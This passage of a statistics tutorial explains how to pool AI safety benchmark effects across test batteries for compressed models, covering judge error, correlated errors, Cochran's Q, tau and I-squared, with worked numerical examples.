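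Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a beta-binomial model also fitted better on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. This matters more than the ranking in a pooled analysis, because understated uncertainty can make Q far too large even when the ranking is right.

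Some evaluators calculate the standard error only from repeated runs of the same items, which leaves out the error from selecting the items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

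### Errors from the judge

An automated judge's errors can change a battery's measured effect as well as its standard error. Suppose a judge flags 70% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate rises by 3 pp, the measured rate rises by 65% of that (70% − 5%), or 1.95 pp. A second battery with the same true effect and a perfect judge would show 3 pp, so their effects would appear to differ.

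Random scoring errors add false changes to b and c. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), automated scoring flagged 63 possible changes in behaviour when a server processed the same prompts in different groupings. A human reviewer found only 17 were genuine. The rest were scoring artefacts, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer labelled differently. If such errors are equally common in both directions, the effect stays about the same and the paired formula correctly gives a larger standard error.

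The wording of the judge's instructions can also cause systematic error. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions and gave them all to one judge model, which labelled six models' responses to 400 HarmBench items. Although the versions shared the same definition of harm, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

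The swing was 39.6 pp for copyright items, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful, but zero for harassment items, where every version gave a rate of 0%. The swing was only 2.1 pp for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels, so the results cannot show which wording was most accurate.

A pooled analysis uses differences between conditions, so some of the effect of the judge's strictness cancels when the same judge scores both. In Zhang's results, the harmful-response rates of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each varied by more than 17 pp across the 12 wordings, while the gap between them varied by 9 pp, from −1.8 to 7.2. Because the gap changed sign, the choice of wording could still decide which model looked safer. More of the error should cancel when comparing a model with its compressed copy, since their replies are usually more similar than those of two unrelated models.

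Messing varied the judge model as well as the wording, with three judges scoring 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreement between judges about particular items added another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but the combination of wording and judge contributed 12.4%, so some wordings affected some judges more than others. The small effect of wording alone seems to conflict with Zhang, but the two studies used different responses, and 94% of Messing's were safe, which gave wording little chance to change the scores.

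In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these sources, so the corrected errors were about two to three times as large. The corrected errors describe the level of a score and allow for generalising to new judges, so it would be wrong to multiply the standard error of a paired effect by the same factor. Error from a judge's overall strictness largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but error from disagreement about particular items may not.

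Adding more items does not reduce this part of the error. In a simulation using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model replies, Messing found that 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value. Averaging over three judges and three prompts would cut the AILuminate standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Repeating the same judge helps much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, under a model that assumed repeated judgements were independent, the interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings.

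### Errors that several batteries share

Errors within a battery usually make its standard error too small and Q too large. Errors shared between batteries can bias the average without changing Q. For example, if one unusually strict judge scores all five batteries and raises every effect by 2 pp, the average is wrong by 2 pp, but Q does not change because the effects stay just as close together.

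The size of the problem depends on the correlation between the batteries' errors, usually written as the Greek letter rho (ρ). Suppose every effect has the same error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. A share ρ of the variance is then common to all the batteries, and only the remaining (1 − ρ) makes them differ from one another. If the true effects are equal, the expected value of Q is therefore

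(k − 1)(1 − ρ)

instead of the usual k − 1. The common part does not average out either. The true variance of the average is s²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, whereas the standard formula gives s²/k. The true standard error is larger than the reported one by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation ρ, with k = 5 | Expected Q if true effects are equal | True standard error ÷ reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
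| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.73 |

The batteries appear to agree better than they should, while the interval is too narrow. A Q close to k − 1 does not rule out a problem either. With ρ at 0.3, standard errors about 16% too small would bring the expected Q back to k − 1 = 4.

Batteries' effect estimates can be correlated because the batteries share a judge or because they share items. Items often overlap because benchmark authors borrow prompts from earlier benchmarks. If two batteries of n₁ and n₂ items share m items, and the shared items are as variable as the rest, the correlation from the overlap is m/√(n₁n₂). For two 500-item batteries with 150 items in common, it would be 0.3.

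The batteries may also share a model run. Testing the same compressed copy on every battery is correct for judging whether that copy is safe, but it provides a sample of only one for judging the compression method. Compressing the model again with different calibration data (the text used to tune the compression) might produce a copy that does better or worse on all five batteries, and only testing several copies would show how much that matters. Server settings can have a similar effect. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to depend on how the server grouped requests. With standard software, 22 labels changed again, but none did when the software's calculations didn't depend on the grouping.

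### Allowing for shared errors

One remedy is to replace the list of standard errors with a covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for each battery. Its diagonal holds the squared standard errors, and every other cell holds the covariance of two batteries' errors, which is their correlation ρ multiplied by both standard errors. The variance of the average is the sum of all the cells after each is multiplied by the weight shares of the batteries in its row and column. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of batteries would raise the standard error of the 1.42 pp average from 0.42 to 0.60 pp and widen its interval from 0.6–2.2 to 0.2–2.6 pp. Q also has a matrix version, which again averages k − 1 when the true effects are equal.

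Many statistical packages also use the matrix to choose new weights. These weights are optimal if the matrix is right and the true effects are equal, but some can be negative. With ρ at 0.3, the jailbreak battery in the example would get a slightly negative weight, so a worse jailbreak result would make the compressed copy look safer. The average would also fall from 1.42 to 0.81 pp. Since ρ is usually a rough guess, it is wiser to keep the original weights and use the matrix only to correct the standard error.

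The analyst can calculate the covariance from overlapping items directly. When batteries share a judge, the best approach is to rescore the replies with several judges or several wordings of the judge's prompt, then measure how the batteries' effects vary together. Three or four wordings give only a crude estimate, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with a range of correlations, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The analyst can also check the result by removing whole groups of related batteries.

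A bootstrap avoids having to guess the covariance that shared items create. It estimates random error by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, which keeps related answers together. With several batteries, the unit should be the underlying request. Each time the bootstrap draws a request, it includes every version of that request from every battery, template and repeated run, under both conditions. The analyst recalculates all the effects and their average for each of perhaps 2,000 samples. The standard deviation of the averages is the corrected standard error, and the covariances between the effects across samples give the covariance matrix.

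Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary evaluations but makes an exception for complicated sampling, and overlapping batteries are a good example. However, the bootstrap only measures variation in whatever it resamples. Zhang's bootstrap resampled HarmBench items, so its intervals for each wording's results exclude any error in the wording itself. If one judge with one set of instructions scored every battery, resampling can't show how the effects might have differed with another judge or other instructions.

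## Measuring disagreement with Cochran's Q, tau and I-squared

Cochran's Q compares the spread of the battery effects with their standard errors. Tau and I-squared are both calculated from Q, but only tau is in percentage points. Tau can be too small to matter when I-squared is 90%, or large enough to change a release decision when I-squared is 20%.

### Calculating Q

The formula for Q is

Q = sum of weight × (effect − average)²

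We use the same inverse-variance weights and common-effect average of 1.42 pp for the five-battery example. Each weight is 1/SE², so each term in Cochran's Q is the number of standard errors between a battery's effect and the average, squared.

| Battery | Effect − average (pp) | Distance in standard errors | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.42 | −0.52 | 0.27 |
| Jailbreaks | 4.58 | 3.06 | 9.33 |
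| Bias | −0.92 | −1.31 | 1.72 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Total | | | 11.57 |

The jailbreak battery contributes 9.33 of the total Q of 11.57, or 81%, although it has 8% of the weight in the average. Removing it would lower Q by slightly more than 9.33, because the average would also move towards the other four effects.

The contributions are worth printing alongside the total, because five batteries that each sat about 1.5 standard errors from the average would give nearly the same Q but would suggest general scatter rather than one unusual battery. Squaring also removes the direction of each deviation, so Q would be the same if compression had reduced unsafe responses on every battery by the amounts in the example.

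### The chi-squared distribution

To judge whether 11.57 is large, we need to know what values Q would tend to take if the batteries had no heterogeneity. Suppose all k batteries have the same true effect, θ, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The difference between each estimated effect and θ, divided by the estimate's standard error, then follows a standard normal distribution. The sum of the squares of these k values follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom (df).

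Nobody knows θ, so Q measures distances from the average instead. The two sums are related by

sum of weight × (effect − θ)² = Q + (sum of weights) × (average − θ)²

The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights, so the last term is the square of a single standard normal draw. That term is independent of Q and accounts for one of the k degrees of freedom on the left, so Q has the remaining k − 1.

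With five batteries, Q has 4 degrees of freedom. If the batteries share a single common effect, Q has a mean of 4 and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. A value of 11.57 or more would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.021), so the data are hard to reconcile with a common effect.

The p-value is the probability of a Q at least this large if the true effects are equal, not the probability that they are equal. It is higher than the roughly 1% chance that random error would produce a result as extreme as the jailbreak one on at least one of five batteries. This is because Q covers every possible pattern of disagreement, and the other four batteries barely disagree.

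### When the standard errors are only estimates

The chi-squared result rests on three assumptions that may not hold for safety batteries. Errors must be independent between batteries, which is unlikely if the batteries share a judge or items. Errors must also be close to normal, which is doubtful when only a few items change. The formula also treats the standard errors as known, although analysts estimate them from the same items that supply the effects.

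The statistician David Hoaglin criticised this last assumption in *Misunderstandings about Q and 'Cochran's Q test' in meta-analysis* (2015). He pointed out that Q does not follow the assumed chi-squared distribution when heterogeneity is absent, and that Cochran deliberately avoided using Q itself as a test. Many researchers who cite Cochran for "Cochran's Q test" do not realise this. *Confidence intervals for the between-study variance in random-effects meta-analysis* accepts that the name is not completely accurate historically, but keeps it to recognise Cochran's contribution.

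*Letter to the Editor on Cohen et al* (2016) explains, citing Cochran, that Q approaches the chi-squared distribution only as the individual experiments become large. In a safety evaluation, this means the approximation improves with more items in each battery, and adding batteries does not fix it.

Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2023), in *On the Q statistic with constant weights in meta-analysis of binary outcomes*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses with equal true effects for each combination of settings and counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly found heterogeneity. When effects were measured as differences in percentage points, with 100 people per study and an event rate of 50% in the control group, the false-alarm rate was about 6% with five studies, 7% with ten and 8% with thirty. The rate rose with the number of studies because each one added another misestimated weight.

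For odds ratios, the test instead tended to miss real heterogeneity. With 40 people per study and a control-group event rate of 10%, it detected heterogeneity less than 5% of the time even when tau was about 0.8 on the log scale, which is a large spread. If Q stops being significant when an analyst switches from percentage points to log odds ratios, the reason may therefore be a weaker test rather than better agreement.

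The method used to calculate the p-value for Q can matter in real data. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin reanalysed 17 trials of doctors' advice to stop smoking, with an average of 836 patients each. On the log odds scale, Q was 24.84 with 16 degrees of freedom, and the usual chi-squared calculation gave p = 0.079. A corrected test from *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic* gave p = 0.035.

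These simulations used separate treatment and control groups, whereas a safety evaluator usually gives the same items to both models. The precision of a paired standard error depends mainly on how many items changed. In the invented 500-item battery, 35 items changed, and a count of 35 has a random error of about 6, or 17%. The battery's weight is uncertain by roughly the same percentage. An error of that size is unlikely to raise a p-value of 0.021 above 0.05, but it could easily do so for a p-value of 0.045.

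Kulinskaya and Hoaglin recommend a version of Q whose weights depend only on sample sizes, so random error in the variances can't affect the weights. This version fits well with weighting batteries by their number of items when few items change. It doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution either, so its p-value must be calculated with its own method, for which they provide programs.

### Estimating tau

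Tau, the standard deviation of the true effects, measures how far apart they are, which a p-value does not. The most widely used formula for estimating tau comes from DerSimonian and Laird, who worked out how large Q should be on average for a given tau and then solved for the tau that matches the observed Q.

When the true effects vary, each measured effect has a variance of SE² + tau² around the overall mean. Multiplying this variance by the battery's weight, 1/SE², gives 1 + weight × tau². Over k batteries, the expected total is k + tau² × (sum of weights).

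That total measures deviations from the true mean. Deviations from the estimated average are smaller, by an expected 1 + tau² × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights). Subtracting this gives

expected Q = (k − 1) + C × tau²

C = sum of weights − (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)

Replacing the expected Q with the observed one and rearranging gives the DerSimonian-Laird estimate:

tau² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1))/C)

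In the example, the weights add up to 5.742 and their squares to 8.286, so C is 5.742 − 8.286/5.742, or 4.299. Q exceeds its expected value of 4 by 7.57. Dividing 7.57 by 4.299 gives a tau² of 1.76, so tau is 1.33 pp.

If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of them lie within 1.33 pp of their mean. This spread is wide relative to the common-effect average of 1.42 pp. The estimate does not show which batteries differ. The data look more like four similar batteries and one outlier than the bell-shaped distribution of true effects that the model describes.

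When Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative tau², so the estimate is set to zero. An estimated tau of zero therefore means that the observed effects vary no more than random error alone would produce on average, though the true effects may still differ.

Other formulas can give noticeably different estimates of tau. The Paule-Mandel method adds tau² to every squared standard error, recalculates the weights and the average, and adjusts tau until the weighted sum of squares equals k − 1. In the example, this gives a tau of 1.74 pp, compared with 1.33 pp from DerSimonian and Laird. The estimate is higher because adding tau² makes the weights more equal, which gives the jailbreak battery more influence. Yang and colleagues report that Paule-Mandel and restricted maximum likelihood are often more accurate when there are few studies or heterogeneity is high. An analyst should choose the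 method before seeing the results and name it in the report.

### Deriving I-squared

If the true effects are equal, Q should be about k − 1. I-squared treats that amount as the part of Q due to random error and expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I-squared = max(0, (Q − df)/Q)

For the five batteries, this is (11.57 − 4)/11.57, or 65%. An equivalent formula shows what the share consists of:

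I-squared = tau²/(tau² + s²)

Here tau² is the DerSimonian-Laird estimate and s² is a typical squared standard error, equal to (k − 1)/C. In the example, s² is 4/4.299, or 0.93, so a typical standard error is 0.96 pp. With tau² at 1.76, I² is 1.76/(1.76 + 0.93), which again gives 65%.

This percentage is a share of the variance, which is in squared units. It does not mean that 65% of the distance between the jailbreak effect and the average is real, or that 65% of the batteries disagree. *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* also proposed H, the square root of Q/df. Here H is 1.70, so the weighted spread of the effects is 1.7 times what we would expect from random error.

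The three main statistics answer different questions and respond differently to the amount of data:

| Statistic | Value in the example | Question | Tends to rise with more batteries? | Tends to rise with more items per battery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, with its p-value | 11.57 (p = 0.021) | Is the disagreement detectable? | Yes | Yes, if the true effects differ |
| I-squared | 65% | What share of the observed variation is heterogeneity? | No | Yes, if the true effects differ |
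| Tau | 1.33 pp | How far apart are the true effects? | No | No |

*Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) uses two medical examples to show how much the number of studies affects Q. Eight trials of amantadine, a drug for preventing influenza, reported reductions in the odds of infection ranging from 16% to 93%, yet Q was not significant (p = 0.09). In 135 comparisons of dropout rates between two classes of antidepressant, Q was highly significant (p = 0.005), although the results were much more consistent. I-squared was 44% for amantadine and 26% for the antidepressants, which is a more plausible order.

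I-squared has no units, so it is also useful to someone surveying hundreds of unrelated meta-analyses. But an evaluator deciding whether to release one model usually already has all the effects in the same units.

### Why I-squared does not measure size

The formula tau²/(tau² + s²) shows the problem. Longer batteries reduce the standard errors, so I-squared rises while tau stays the same. Suppose the true effects on five batteries have a standard deviation of exactly 1 pp, and all five batteries have the same standard error:

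| Standard error of each battery (pp) | Relative number of items | Tau (pp) | Expected Q | I-squared at that Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.0 | 68 | 94% |

Compression does the same damage in each row. The evaluator in the last row has sixteen times as many items, so there is less random error and heterogeneity accounts for a larger share of the variation. As the number of items grows without limit, I-squared approaches 100% for any tau above zero, even 0.01 pp.

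Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Basics of meta-analysis* that readers usually want to know how much an effect varies across populations. If a treatment improves a score by 50 points on average, it matters whether the improvement ranges from 40 to 60 points or from 10 to 90. An I-squared of 50% is compatible with either range.

*Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated the effect of study size with data from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. The original trials showed little sign of heterogeneity, with an I-squared of 18.6% and a Q of 85 (p = 0.095). The estimated tau² was 0.018 on the log odds scale, which gives a tau of 0.13. A trial one standard deviation above the mean would therefore have an odds ratio about 14% higher.

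They then simulated the same 70 trials with 4, 16 and 64 times as many patients. They drew a new effect for every trial from a random-effects model, keeping tau² at 0.018 and dividing the trial's squared standard error by 4, 16 or 64. Keeping the observed effects and shrinking only the standard errors would have been unrealistic, because in a larger trial the observed effect would be closer to its true value.

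| Size of trials | Estimated tau² | Q | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 | 85 | 18.6% |
| 4 times | 0.008 | 98 | 29.2% |
| 16 times | 0.027 | 454 | 84.8% |
| 64 times | 0.028 | 1,708 | 96.0% |

The estimates of tau² vary because each simulated row is a single random draw. With tau² held at 0.018, the formula gives an expected I-squared of about 48%, 79% and 94% at the three larger sizes, so the rise towards 100% is not due to chance. The value of 29.2% in the second row was low because that draw happened to produce a small tau².

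Rücker and colleagues also tested for this pattern in 157 real meta-analyses with yes-or-no outcomes. After excluding 58 in which both tau² and I-squared were zero, they fitted a regression that predicted I-squared from tau and the median study size. Among meta-analyses with the same tau, doubling the median study size was associated with an I-squared about 6 percentage points higher. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because larger studies may differ from smaller ones in other ways, but it shows that the dependence also appears in real meta-analyses.

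Part of the confusion may come from R-squared, the share of variance that a regression explains. R-squared gets closer to a fixed true value as data are added, but I-squared does so only if new studies are about the same size as the old ones. Rücker and colleagues note that large trials often follow small ones. Safety benchmarks could show the same trend, and if evaluators move to longer batteries, their I-squared values will rise even if the effects of compression become no more variable.

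Higgins and Thompson acknowledged this property when they proposed I-squared. In a passage quoted by Rücker and colleagues, they explain that sets of studies with the same tau but different amounts of sampling error will give different values of I-squared, and they recommend estimating the between-study variance to describe the underlying variability. Higgins and colleagues were less careful in their later paper. They described the heterogeneity among the antidepressant trials as small because I-squared was 26%, but I-squared alone can't show how large the heterogeneity is.

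### Testing the 25%, 50% and 75% labels

The same 2003 paper proposed the customary labels of low, moderate and high for I-squared values of 25%, 50% and 75%. Higgins and colleagues offered them "tentatively" and warned that a naive categorisation would not suit all circumstances. They had found that I-squared was 0% in about half of 509 Cochrane meta-analyses and above 50% in about a quarter. The labels therefore give some idea of what is common in medicine, though those frequencies reflect the typical size of medical trials as well as their heterogeneity.

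Later guidance made the boundaries for I-squared less rigid. According to Rücker and colleagues, an old version of Cochrane's handbook called values above 50% substantial. By 2008, a newer version used overlapping ranges, in which 30% to 60% "may represent moderate heterogeneity" and 50% to 90% may be substantial. It also said that thresholds could mislead. Some reviewers still treated 50% as a cutoff above which they must not pool results.

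We can test the labels by converting them to percentage points. For a typical standard error s, an I-squared of 25% corresponds to a tau of 0.58 × s, 50% to a tau equal to s, and 75% to a tau of 1.73 × s. For the item counts in the table, we assume that 7% of a battery's items change, as in the invented 500-item battery.

| Typical standard error (pp) | Approximate items per battery | Tau at "low" (25%) | Tau at "moderate" (50%) | Tau at "high" (75%) |
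|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 170 | 1.15 pp | 2.00 pp | 3.46 pp |
| 1.0 | 690 | 0.58 pp | 1.00 pp | 1.73 pp |
| 0.25 | 11,000 | 0.14 pp | 0.25 pp | 0.43 pp |

The I-squared labels "low" and "high" can rank sets of batteries in the wrong order for an evaluator's decision. Low heterogeneity among batteries of 170 items corresponds to a tau of 1.15 pp, while high heterogeneity among batteries of 11,000 items corresponds to a tau of only 0.43 pp. An evaluator with a decision margin of 2 pp would have much more reason to worry about the first.

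In the five-battery example, the I-squared label also depends on the number of items. With tau at 1.33 pp, the expected I-squared would be about 32% if every battery had a quarter as many items, and 88% if every battery had four times as many. The actual value of 65% lies between moderate and high. An evaluator who refused to pool results when I-squared was above 50% could meet that rule by running shorter tests, which would make the disagreement harder to detect but no smaller.

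Yang and colleagues conclude that fixed I-squared thresholds such as 50% lack theoretical justification. They favour absolute I-squared, which compares tau² with the variance between individuals instead of the squared standard error. Adding participants to a study does not systematically change absolute I-squared. In 58 studies of a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, most of their estimation methods gave an I-squared above 97% but an absolute I-squared between 13% and 23%, which they class as low or only just moderate.

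Absolute I-squared does not depend on study size, but it is still a ratio. In the questionnaire example, tau was more than 2 points and the pooled average about 6 points, so the studies differed considerably on the original scale. They looked similar only relative to the large differences between individual patients. Yang and colleagues borrowed their category boundaries from a scale of agreement between raters and present them as a descriptive aid.

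The measure would be even less helpful for safety batteries. Yang and colleagues developed it for continuous outcomes, but we can calculate the same ratio for the invented 500-item battery, where each item scores +1, −1 or 0. The standard deviation between items is about 26 pp, so a tau of 1.33 pp would account for 0.3% of the combined variance, and a tau of 5 pp for less than 4%. Individual items vary so much that almost any disagreement between batteries would look negligible.

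Tau has no universal threshold either, but an evaluator can use its units to set a sensible one. In an example from Rücker and colleagues, a reviewer decides before the analysis that studies with odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to pool. The standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios is 0.22, so the reviewer sets the limit for tau at 0.22. When tau is low, pooling may be useful even if I-squared is high.

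Researchers who compare physical measurements also use tau. They call it "dark uncertainty" because it measures variation between laboratories that the stated errors do not explain. *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, a guide to combining such measurements, recommends considering the relative size of tau as well as the p-value from Q when deciding whether results are consistent.

### A pooling rule that uses both statistics

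Some AI researchers already set limits on I-squared and tau in advance. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations but can also make the model worse at other tasks. To test whether this harm was greater in compressed models, they steered the original and compressed copies to matched levels of positive or negative sentiment, then measured how much accuracy each lost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

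Bhandari and Wade pool results across language models rather than test batteries, but the statistics work the same way. Each effect is the accuracy a compressed model loses when steered minus the accuracy the original loses, so a positive number means the compressed model loses more. They chose an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points in either direction. Their preregistered rule allowed a confirmatory pooled result only if I-squared was below 50% and tau was no more than 0.058 (5.8 percentage points), both between models and between the behaviours they steered. They would report any pool that failed this rule descriptively.

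| | 8-bit copies (INT8) | 4-bit copies (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 pp | 1.2 pp |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 pp | −8.0 pp |
| Pooled effect (90% interval) | −1.0 pp (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 pp (−6.7 to 3.3) |
| Tau between models | 0 | 4.7 pp |
| I-squared | 0% | 81% |

The 8-bit pool met the limits on both tau and I-squared. Its three estimates differ by up to 3.6 percentage points, but Q recalculated from the published intervals is about 1.3. This is below 2, the expected value for three models, so tau and I-squared are both zero. The 4-bit pool met the tau limit but failed the I-squared limit. Bhandari and Wade treat both results as descriptive because the preregistered analysis requires 12 combinations of model and behaviour, and they had only three.

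Most of the disagreement in the 4-bit pool comes from Mistral, which contributes about 8.5 of a Q of about 10.5, recalculated from the published intervals. Bhandari and Wade partly explain this by noting that compression to 4 bits had already cut Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so it had less accuracy left to lose. Compression lowered the other models' accuracy by less than 4 pp. This pool rightly failed, because the pooled effect of −1.7 pp poorly summarizes two models near +1 pp and one at −8 pp.

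However, it failed for a questionable reason. Since I-squared is tau²/(tau² + s²), where s is the typical standard error, requiring I-squared to be below 50% is the same as requiring tau to be below s. The preregistered rule therefore sets two limits on tau: a fixed limit of 5.8 pp and a limit equal to the typical standard error, which was about 2.3 pp for the 4-bit copies.

The second limit worked well here because the standard error happened to be smaller than the 3 pp margin. With a fifth as much data, the typical standard error would have been about 5.2 pp, so a tau of 4.7 pp would have given an I-squared of 45% and the pool would have passed both tests. The limit would have fallen to 0.23 pp with a hundred times as much data, and a difference between models too small to matter could have blocked the pool.

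The fixed limit of 5.8 pp has a different problem. It is nearly twice the equivalence margin. Bhandari and Wade took it from a power analysis, which estimates whether a study is likely to reach a conclusion. A power analysis is a reasonable way to plan how much data to collect, but it does not determine how much disagreement is acceptable. If the average effect were exactly zero, the true effects were normally distributed and tau were 5.8 pp, about 60% of models would have a true effect larger than 3 pp in either direction. Even at the observed tau of 4.7 pp, the figure would be 52%.

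A rule of this kind should be based on tau, with a limit set from the decision margin. If the average effect is zero and tau is half the margin, about 95% of the true effects fall within the margin. For a 3 pp margin, that limit would be 1.5 pp, and the 4-bit pool would fail on tau alone. The limit has to be lower when the average effect is already harmful. An average deterioration of 1 pp leaves 2 pp before the margin, so tau would have to be about 1 pp to keep the margin two standard deviations away.

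A handful of models or batteries gives only a rough estimate of tau, which is the main argument against relying on it. Bhandari and Wade acknowledge this about their own values. But adding I-squared to the rule brings in no further information about heterogeneity, because it comes from the same Q, so the zeros for both statistics in the 8-bit pool count as a single piece of evidence.

I-squared is more useful for deciding what to test next. When it is low, most of the observed variation is random error, and adding items to the existing batteries is the best way to find out whether their effects differ. When it is high, longer batteries would mainly measure the same differences more precisely, so the evaluator would learn more by examining the batteries that contribute most to Q or by adding new ones that test the same kinds of harm.

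## Reading Q and I-squared when there are few batteries

With three to six batteries, there are only two to five degrees of freedom for estimating heterogeneity, however many items each battery contains. The Q test then often fails to detect real differences between batteries, I-squared is often zero even when the true effects differ, and the estimate of tau can be several times too large or too small.

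### How often Q misses real disagreement

Take k batteries with the same standard error, SE, and normally distributed true effects with standard deviation tau. Each measured effect then has a variance of SE² + tau², but Q divides the squared deviations by SE² alone, so

Q = (1 + tau²/SE²) × a chi-squared value with k − 1 degrees of freedom

Suppose there are four batteries and tau equals SE, so the true I-squared is 50% and the multiplier is 2. A test at the 5% level rejects homogeneity when Q exceeds 7.81, which requires a chi-squared value above 3.91, so its power is 27%. At the 10% level the threshold for Q is 6.25, and the power rises to 37%. The reported I-squared is zero whenever Q is 3 or less, which happens in 32% of analyses.

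False alarms are also common. Without heterogeneity the multiplier is 1, and I-squared exceeds 50% whenever Q exceeds 6, or 11% of the time. The same calculation works for other numbers of batteries:

| Batteries | Q significant at 5% (true I² = 50%) | Q significant at 10% (true I² = 50%) | I² reported as 0% (true I² = 50%) | I² reported above 50% (true I² = 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 32% | 39% | 14% |
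| 4 | 27% | 37% | 32% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 42% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 | 35% | 46% | 22% | 8% |
| 20 | 72% | 81% | 4% | under 1% |

An evaluator would need about 26 batteries for Q to have 80% power at the 5% level to detect a tau equal to the standard error. With only four batteries, tau would have to be 2.6 times the standard error, which is a true I-squared of 87%. If each of the four has a standard error of 1 pp, the test misses a tau of 2 pp a third of the time. Von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I² can be biased in small meta-analyses*, points out that Q loses further power when one study is much larger than the rest.

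### The spread and bias of I-squared

I-squared is calculated from Q, so it is just as erratic. With four batteries and a true value of 50%, fewer than half of analyses (46%) give an estimate between 25% and 75%. About a third give zero, and 11% give a value above 75%, which is conventionally labeled high.

I-squared is also biased when there are few batteries. Von Hippel identifies two causes that work in opposite directions. Rounding negative values up to zero raises the average, while dividing by Q, which is itself uncertain, lowers it. Rounding matters more when heterogeneity is low. With seven studies and no heterogeneity, I-squared averages 12% instead of zero.

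When the true I-squared is 80%, the full calculation for seven studies gives an average I-squared of about 71%, a bias of −9 percentage points. Von Hippel reports an average of 52%, a bias of −28 points, which looks like a mistake because the paper's own formula gives a bias of −10 points before rounding. A true value of 64%, which is 0.8 squared, would give an average of 52%, so von Hippel may have squared the 80% by accident. The bias is still substantial for smaller sets. With four equally precise batteries, I-squared averages 14%, 35% and 63% when the true values are 0%, 50% and 80%.

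I-squared can take a long time to settle. In *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I²) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals*, Thorlund, Imberger and colleagues (2012) recalculated I-squared after every year of publication for 16 Cochrane meta-analyses, each with more than 30 trials. In ten of them, I-squared varied by more than 40 percentage points. For trials of ribavirin and interferon in hepatitis C, it ranged from 0% to 81%.

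In three of the 16 meta-analyses, I-squared was always within 20 points of its final value. In the other 13, it took a median of 11 trials to stay that close. Across all 16, I-squared took a median of 20 trials to stay within 10 points. Some of this movement may reflect later trials being larger or different, rather than random error. Either way, few safety evaluations will have 11 batteries that are similar enough to average together.

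### Intervals for I-squared and tau

An interval shows how little a single I-squared value reveals. Thorlund and colleagues used the test-based method, which Higgins and Thompson proposed along with I-squared itself. It starts from H, the square root of Q/(k − 1), and works on the logarithmic scale. When Q is larger than k,

standard error of ln H = ln H / (√(2Q) − √(2k − 3))

In the five-battery example, Q is 11.57 and H is 1.70, so ln H is 0.531. The denominator of the standard error formula is 4.81 − 2.65, or 2.16, which gives a standard error of 0.245. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for ln H of 0.050 to 1.012. Since I-squared equals 1 − 1/H², its 95% interval runs from 10% to 87%. The estimate is 65%, but the interval includes values well below the "low" label and well above the "high" one.

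A separate formula for the standard error applies when Q is smaller. If four batteries give a Q of exactly 3, I-squared is 0% and its interval runs from 0% to 85%. Reporting "I² = 0%" without the interval makes the evidence that the batteries are consistent look much stronger than it is.

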